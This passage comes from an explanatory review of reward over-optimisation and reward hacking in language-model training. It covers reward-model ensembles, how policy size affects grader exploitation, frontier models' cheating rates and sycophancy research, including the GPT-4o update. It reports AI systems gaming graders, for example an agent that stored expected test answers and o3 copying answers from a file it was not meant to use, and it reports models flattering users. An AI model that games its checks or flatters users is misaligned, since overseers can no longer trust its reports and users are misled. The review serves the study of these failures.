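The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. In direct methods the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The benefit of size is therefore consistent with what Gao's team found for reward models, even though they also found that policy size hardly matters.

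Smaller models also relied more heavily on length, a simple feature that tends to correlate with preferences between summaries. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but the corrected models still over-optimised.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and no rater saw C. The DPO loss is smallest when training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the base policy gave A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whether the trained policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 1% and C the remaining 98%. For real prompts, almost every possible response is absent from the data, as C is here. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial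 probability to sequences outside the data.

Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had no discernible relationship to the quality of the summaries, so this ordinary check did not show which models wrote poor summaries.

### Size does not guarantee robustness

Gao's team varied the size of the reward model and held the rest of the setup fixed, but the published reward models that developers choose among differ in many ways at once. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. For most pairs, lawyers drafted or revised the question and the good answer, covering law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs came from an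 existing benchmark.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the good answer, first across all 967 test pairs and then in cases where the flaw was a missing caveat.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | All flaws | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 | 68% | 71% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70% | 74% |
| GRM | 3 | 74% | 21% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 | 83% | 76% |
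| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71% | 57% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 | 84% | 63% |
| FsfairX | 8 | 72% | 40% |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 80% | 77% |

The 20-billion-parameter model scored below one with 3 billion parameters. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model had a higher average than the smaller one (80% against 70%), but it did worse on two of the three kinds of false or unsupported authority. The eight models also differ in their data and base models, so these results don't refute Gao's law, but they do show that those other differences can outweigh a sixfold difference in size. A policy can also get a high score by exploiting just one serious weakness, and every model chose correctly less than 70% of the time on at least one kind of flaw.

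The test measures how a reward model chooses between prepared answers, not what happens when a policy optimises against it, so the average could be a poor guide to how soon each model would fail in training.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If the models make different mistakes, the group should be harder to exploit than any one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

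Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement makes the reward pessimistic. Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a rival response 1.5. The first response wins if the scores are averaged, by 2 to 1.5, but loses if the lowest score is used, by 1 to 1.5. It also loses if half the variance is subtracted from the average, because its score falls to 0 while the rival's stays at 1.5.

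The team tested these rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither pessimistic rule led to any over-optimisation. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by about 75% when the team flipped a quarter of the labels. The plain average over-optimised with these noisy labels.

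Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Pessimism reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, and the policy then learned noticeably less. The gains from ensembles also added to those from larger reward models and more data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to compare reward models built from different pretraining runs. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of no more than 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they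 gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time on two of the three tasks. This disagreement did not disappear at larger sizes, and reinforcement learning increased it.

Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better than ensembles like Coste's, whose members all came from one run. These shared errors also weaken Anthropic's split test, whose two reward models came from the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such a test may understate reward hacking.

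Even the mixed ensembles failed when all their members shared an error. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Summaries became too long when models were rewarded for quality and too short when they were rewarded for factual accuracy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the gap between the ensemble's policy and the ideal one shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, adding more brings the policy closer to the best one for the biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this kind of failure when language models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but after long training accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept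 rising.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction, which reweights old comparisons, did well when a gold model judged the results. On the summarising task, the correction raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% with PPO to 74% for a 1-billion-parameter policy, and from 65% with GRPO, a relative of PPO, to 80% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The gains on a chat task were only three or four percentage points.

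The reweighting itself may account for little of this. The method also changes the KL penalty, measuring divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the original one. A separate set of single runs with the smallest policy isolates that change:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
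| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining gain of one to four points is hard to distinguish from chance, since repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of two or three points. Keeping training stable also required flattening the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that should count a hundred times as much as another then counts only about 0.5% more. The experiments therefore support moving the penalty's reference point more strongly than the theory behind the reweighting.

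Liu and colleagues tried a more direct repair, which was to edit the reward model's weights. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. They took flawed answers that the model had scored too highly, calculated the average difference between their features and those of good answers, and removed that direction from the weights. On the targeted flaws, accuracy rose by 15 to 36 percentage points across the eight models, while fine-tuning on similar examples raised it by at most 17. On other flaws, the edit changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 points. The method takes little compute and no retraining, but it requires known examples of the flaw.

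### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model makes these experiments affordable, but its score only approximates quality. Gao's team published the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes as a structural weakness in roads. That answer had a gold score of 0.55, so by the experiment's standard the extra optimisation had improved the response.

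In Gao's experiments, the gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models. If they share an error, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold reward, and the experiment will understate over-optimisation. This is a realistic concern, because Eisenstein found that related reward models overrate the same responses. Partly for this reason, his team also had a separate language model judge the results.

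Simulated labels also leave out important kinds of human error. The gold model in Gao's study was perfectly consistent. Coste's and Aouad's teams added noise, but random noise does not reproduce the mistakes that raters share. Human raters also get tired, and a policy may learn to persuade them.

Stiennon's experiment shows that quality also rises and then falls with human judges, not only with gold models. The constants are much less certain. Aouad's team list a test with human preferences as future work, and a divergence that is safe in one of these simulations may not be safe with real raters.

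Gao and colleagues distinguish a reward model's failure to match its labels from the labels' failure to match what people want, which they illustrate with the robot hand. The second failure is the most important thing their experiment leaves out. In their simulation the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so optimising against a proxy that copied them perfectly would never lead to over-optimisation.

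## Whether stronger models exploit their graders more

In Gao's 2022 comparison of two policy sizes, the larger policy exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one. Newer experiments cover more sizes and far more capable models, but few use a reward model trained on human choices. Their grader, meaning whatever produces the score, is usually unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), a rubric that an AI model applies, or an AI judge.

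All of these are proxies, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same mismatch between score and goal arises with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect. The experiments can therefore show how a policy's size or training changes its use of a given flaw, but not how many such flaws a reward model learned from people would have. Exploiting a unit test can earn full marks every time, whereas exploiting a reward model's error may add only a fraction of a point, and a rater who notices the trick can mark it down in the next round of comparisons. Exploit rates from coding tasks are therefore a poor guide to the rates for a chat assistant.

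### Sudden changes in early simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for a traffic simulator, an epidemic simulator, a blood-glucose simulator and an Atari game, and trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular size.

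In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic behind it a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car made no progress. Little in the smaller networks' results suggested that this would happen.

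How often the true reward fell depended on the type of flaw. It fell in one of the four cases where the reward measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where the reward measured the wrong thing or only part of the road network. The exception among those five was an Atari game in which a plane earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, which also raised the game score that the team used as the true reward.

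Pan and colleagues also tried other ways to make an agent more capable, testing each in one environment. Longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration and more accurate information about infections all eventually lowered the true reward. But these networks were trained from scratch and had no knowledge of what the designers wanted. A large language model has been trained on a lot of text about commuting, so it might find the exploit sooner but also recognise that it defeats the designers' purpose.

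### Three experiments on policy size

In 2026, three teams trained language models of different sizes against flawed graders, and they found three different trends.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions. A rubric for each question listed points that a good answer should include, and a cheap AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided which of them an answer had met. Three stronger models from different companies checked those decisions. Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of newly credited points that all three models rejected.

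Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used programming contest problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set, which was not used in training, showed whether a program worked. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete set.

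Yao's team trained models that answer questions about images and should refuse risky requests. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. They used a much larger model to judge whether each response was an exploit.

| Experiment and measure | 1.5B–2B | 4B | 7B–8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues: rise during training in the share of new credit that was undeserved | | | about 25 points | about 25 points | about 25 points |
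| Beigi and colleagues: programs that were hacks at the end of training | 8% | | 48% | 65% | |
| Yao and colleagues: responses that were exploits, simplest reward | 43% | 33% | 19% | | 18% |

In the rubric experiment, the undeserved share of newly earned credit rose from about 39% to about 64% at every policy size. All three policies finished with similar scores from the cheap grader, but the panel scored the larger policies higher. The overall gap between earned and deserved reward was therefore smaller for larger policies, even though their new credit was about as likely to be undeserved.

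In the programming experiment, hacking jumped between the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To find out what the models had learned, Beigi's team showed them fixed programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass those tests while failing the real task. The 14-billion-parameter model began giving good answers to these questions at about training steps 27, 47 and 103, respectively, but didn't begin hacking frequently until step 164. By the end of training, it answered all three well for 78% of a set of hacked programs, compared with 10% for the smallest model. The smallest model probably hacked less because it never learned how to fool the tests.

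The rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters is less certain, because the 7-billion-parameter result appears to come from a base model and the 14-billion-parameter result from one already tuned to follow instructions. That tuning raised scores on the three questions in every model family the team tested, so it may account for some of the difference.

In the image experiment, the exploit was to refuse, which even the smallest model could do. Larger models were better at the intended task and did it more often. A reward that also compared responses with reference answers reduced exploits at every size, from 26% at 2 billion parameters to 12% at 32 billion. Under the simplest reward, though, the judge still rated 55% of the largest model's responses worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning.

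Yao's team then tried an extreme reward that paid five points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else. With this reward, the effect of size depended on the training algorithm:

- With GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses were exploits, with no large change between 2 and 8 billion parameters.
- With RLOO, which compares each response with the average reward of the others for the same prompt, the rate was 67% to 68% at all three sizes.
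- With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how far one update can move the policy, the rate fell from 67% at 2 billion parameters to 49% at 4 billion and 46% at 8 billion.

The team suggests that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards by rescaling them within each group of responses, while RLOO passes them on efficiently. But a policy can score well under this reward only by using the phrase, so a low exploit rate partly means that the algorithm was slow to optimise. That would be a drawback if the reward were accurate.

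### More reinforcement learning at the same size

Some pairs of models share an architecture and pretraining but differ in their later training, which helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of size.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, code optimisation and file recovery. Each task had an honest solution, but also shortcuts such as skipping a required step or reading information meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on written examples after pretraining, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differed in all their training after pretraining.

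In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found the same trend in four pairs of open models, tested in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one setting, a model had to record sales for the quarter but could reach its quota only by logging sales that didn't count. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average exploit rate by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model in each pair. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other reasoning models' answers.

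Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Most of the models had been trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so the larger rise in coding suggests that they carried over habits from training. Some of the increase also reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they had a chance to cheat.

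Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited their graders more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The amount of training therefore seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning, although both usually make a model more capable.

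### Smaller gaps on hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The team asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked those features in combination, as ordinary users would need them. The team defined reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

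Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. But when visible scores are all close to 100%, the gap is almost the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests, and a better programmer will fail fewer of those. The team inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked alone but not together. One database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that handled different commands could not share information. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the agent meant to exploit the tests.

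One of the rare exploits came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent stored the expected answers to the visible tests and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The surrounding search program discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but selection by score had a similar effect to best-of-n sampling.

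The gap was also wider on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Why the results differ

Splitting exploitation into three steps resolves much of the disagreement. A model fails to solve a task honestly, finds a flaw in the grader, and uses it. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a rough exploit rate. In the invented figures below, each model uses 80% of the flaws it finds.

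| Model and tasks | Fails honestly | Finds a flaw | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Medium model | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Strong model | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 50% | 90% | 36% |

On the same tasks, exploitation rises with capability while models are learning to find flaws, then falls once they can usually succeed without them. This pattern fits the programming experiment, where exploitation rose because only the larger models could find the flaws, and the image experiment, where it fell because refusing was easy at every size and larger models needed to do it less.

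The fall in exploit rates reverses when tasks get harder. Thaman made versions of his tasks that needed about twice as many steps to solve honestly but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models he tested, from 11.8% to 19.6% in OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but it is unlikely that rates rose in every model by chance. The result matters because the argument that failures grow with capability assumes that people give better models harder work.

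The third step, whether a model uses a flaw it has found, depends heavily on its training. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally capable on Thaman's standard tasks, completing 88.5% and 87.9% of them, but Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut, while o3 did so in 11.8% of runs. Some of those runs also contradict the simple model above, because o3 took a shortcut when it could easily have solved the task honestly. In one log-analysis task, it copied the answer from a file it was not supposed to use, which took two steps instead of about eight.

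Beigi's experiment also distinguishes a model's ability to hack from how much it hacks. Among the models compared, which varied in size and family, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters best understood how to fool the tests, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. The team suggests that its safety training made it hack less.

### When the grader improves too

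Most of these experiments keep the same flawed grader throughout, which Leike's plan is meant to avoid. Mahmoud's team repeated their 7-billion-parameter run with a better grader, which agreed with the panel on 92% of rubric points, compared with 83% for the weaker one. With the better grader, the undeserved share of new credit stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end, while the policy trained with the better grader kept nearly all of its own.

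The panel is made of AI models, but when medical and science experts graded answers to other questions, its verdicts matched theirs about as well as experts' verdicts usually match one another. The team ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the better grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 86% of questions. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% penalised errors or other faults. Human raters who reward thoroughness but rarely check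 facts could create the same incentive.

Thaman closed off shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the grader, checking intermediate steps and randomising some outputs. This cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. In SpecBench, giving agents tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database but widened it by 25 points for a compiler, where the agent struggled to satisfy the extra tests at once. Better graders help most when a model can already do the intended work but has had no incentive to do it.

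### Exploit rates in successive frontier models

The open models in these experiments are much less capable than frontier models. Developers and outside evaluators report some rates of grader exploitation for frontier models, but they use different tasks and definitions.

Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they cheat the tests. It runs the tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat. The figures below come from summaries of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a web page on the Mythos Preview card, gives the figures for the first two models, and All Things How gives those for Opus 4.7.

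| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, the rate shows no clear trend. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a small set of attempts, so the lower rate for Mythos Preview could be due to chance. With the instruction, the rate fell by two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Both cheat equally often by default, so the newer model is still able to cheat but is more willing to follow an explicit request.

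Asking models not to cheat used to work less well. In tests that METR ran in 2025, models hacked 80% of the time both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat. Asking them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports these results.

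A model that seldom misbehaves on one set of tasks may still cheat often on another. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour overall as Opus 4.5. But METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of software tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's digest of the report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

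In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if runs with cheating were left out. METR considered none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability, and noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

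Rogero concludes that "results are mixed" on whether more capable models hack more often. More capable models generally hacked more in a comparison by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, except among OpenAI's GPT models. They also hacked more on *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Since the exception is a different developer in each comparison, a single trend with capability seems unlikely. The evidence better supports Rogero's other claim, that exploits have become more sophisticated, with more steps and more explicit reasoning about the grader.

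These rates count only cheating somebody detected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

A drop in cheating can also be temporary. Beigi's team replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones partway through training, when 40% of the model's programs were hacks. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the model still explained how to fool the flawed tests almost as well as before. When the team brought the flawed tests back, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

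## Whether human ratings favour agreement over accuracy

If human raters prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, they can reward a wrong answer, just as a flawed test can pass a program that doesn't work. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, is easier to study than most faults because researchers can change the user's stated belief and see whether the model's answer changes too.

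### Early findings

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran the first large test of whether language models favour answers that match a user's views, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In each prompt, an invented user gave a self-description, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or research on language models. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that the user would favour, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions. Models showed this pattern before any RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. But the reward models scored agreeing answers higher, so training did not discourage them.

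In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more ordinary conversations. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least. If the user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistants analysed it as hers, although they could name the real author when asked.

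To test whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma's team took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model using only those features predicted the raters' choices correctly 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

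Raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Optimising responses against the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

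They then gave the same reward model extra dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-n sampling with this version chose more truthful answers, so the reward model could already recognise many of the truthful answers but by default gave too little weight to truth.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

A six-point preference seems too weak to explain an assistant that apologises for correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how optimisation can enlarge it. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, and they derive how much any behaviour changes under the ideal policy of the penalised objective:

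change in average behaviour = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z

Here g measures the behaviour. For example, g could be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses, and Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over those responses. The result follows from the ideal policy's formula, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/λ)/Z. A behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it have larger multipliers on average.

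Suppose every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, and λ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. This raises agreement with the false belief from 50% to 73% if the base policy agrees half the time, but only to about 13% if it starts at 5%.

The starting point matters because the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.05 when p is 5%. A model that is confident of the facts therefore drifts less. Stronger optimisation can still overcome that confidence, as the same one-point gap shows at smaller values of λ:

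| λ | Agreement from a start of 50% | From 5% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 89% | 13% |

Light optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy optimisation, the highest scores decide the result. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the error unusually well, score 4. Corrections then average 0.2. If half the responses agree at the start, agreement rises to 56% when λ is 2, but as optimisation gets stronger it falls to 42% when λ is 1 and 5% when λ is 0.5. If a few flattering answers score extremely well, agreement can instead fall under light optimisation and rise under heavy optimisation. A developer who checks only the average scores could therefore be wrong about whether agreement will rise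 or fall.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation can only amplify an existing gap in reward, so the gap has to come from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can produce it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters choose one over the other, ln(p/(1 − p)). If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, roughly the largest effect that Sharma's team found for any feature, the gap is 0.24 points. With λ at 0.2, that is enough to raise agreement from 50% to 77%.

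This calculation holds everything else equal, but raters also reward truthfulness. A correction is usually more truthful than agreement, so the two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong.

A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters choose agreement more often, because its scores reflect the log-odds of those choices, which give lopsided choices extra weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

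Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the user's misconception. Shapira's team conjecture, without testing it, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

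They compared how publicly available reward models score agreement and correction. For each question on which a user had expressed a false belief or challenged an answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The reward models favoured correction on the majority, which fits Sharma's mixed results.

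The measured gaps also predicted the effect of optimisation. The team divided the questions by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to another model's responses. A larger n made sycophantic answers more common on questions where the reward was higher for agreement, and rarer where it was higher for correction. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised predecessor.

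### A correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

penalty = λ × ln(average exp(r/λ) for agreement / average exp(r/λ) for correction)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with a one-point gap, the penalty is one point, which returns agreement to its starting rate of 50% or 5%. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy of all those that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the team also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy steady on average.

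The penalty needs a detector for responses that endorse the user's view. It applies only where that view is false, because otherwise it would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Users often imply their views, and a response can endorse a view through what it leaves out, so any detector will make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. The correction also doesn't remove the sycophancy the base policy already had, which was most of the sycophancy in Perez's experiments. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Shapira's team left to future work whether their smaller correction preserves more of the model's usefulness.

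### Paid raters and users choose differently

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it does not prove that raters prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two at Meta by having an AI grader judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 responses, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The team then applied it to three collections of human comparisons:

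- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection, in which paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had made the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare responses to their own prompts.
- Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

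| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, crowdworkers and Arena users both chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. But when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the crowdworkers' preference for agreement nearly disappeared, while the Arena users' preference was stronger than it was for valid factual claims. The crowdworkers' preference also fell from 12.5 points in low-stakes conversations to 2.9 in high-stakes ones, while the Arena users' rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

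People may be more forgiving of flattery about their own conduct, which would explain this pattern. It isn't a clean test, because the three groups also saw different prompts and responses from different models, and followed different instructions. Bhattacharjee's team conclude that the usual explanation, that raters simply like agreement, is too broad. They add that even appropriate agreement could cause trouble, because if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong.

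Shapira and colleagues suggest using rules or AI models as evaluators to avoid inheriting raters' biases. Bhattacharjee's experiment with AI judges shows that this can bring the bias back in another form. The team searched for values that might lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

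### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a commercial product involved users' ratings. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

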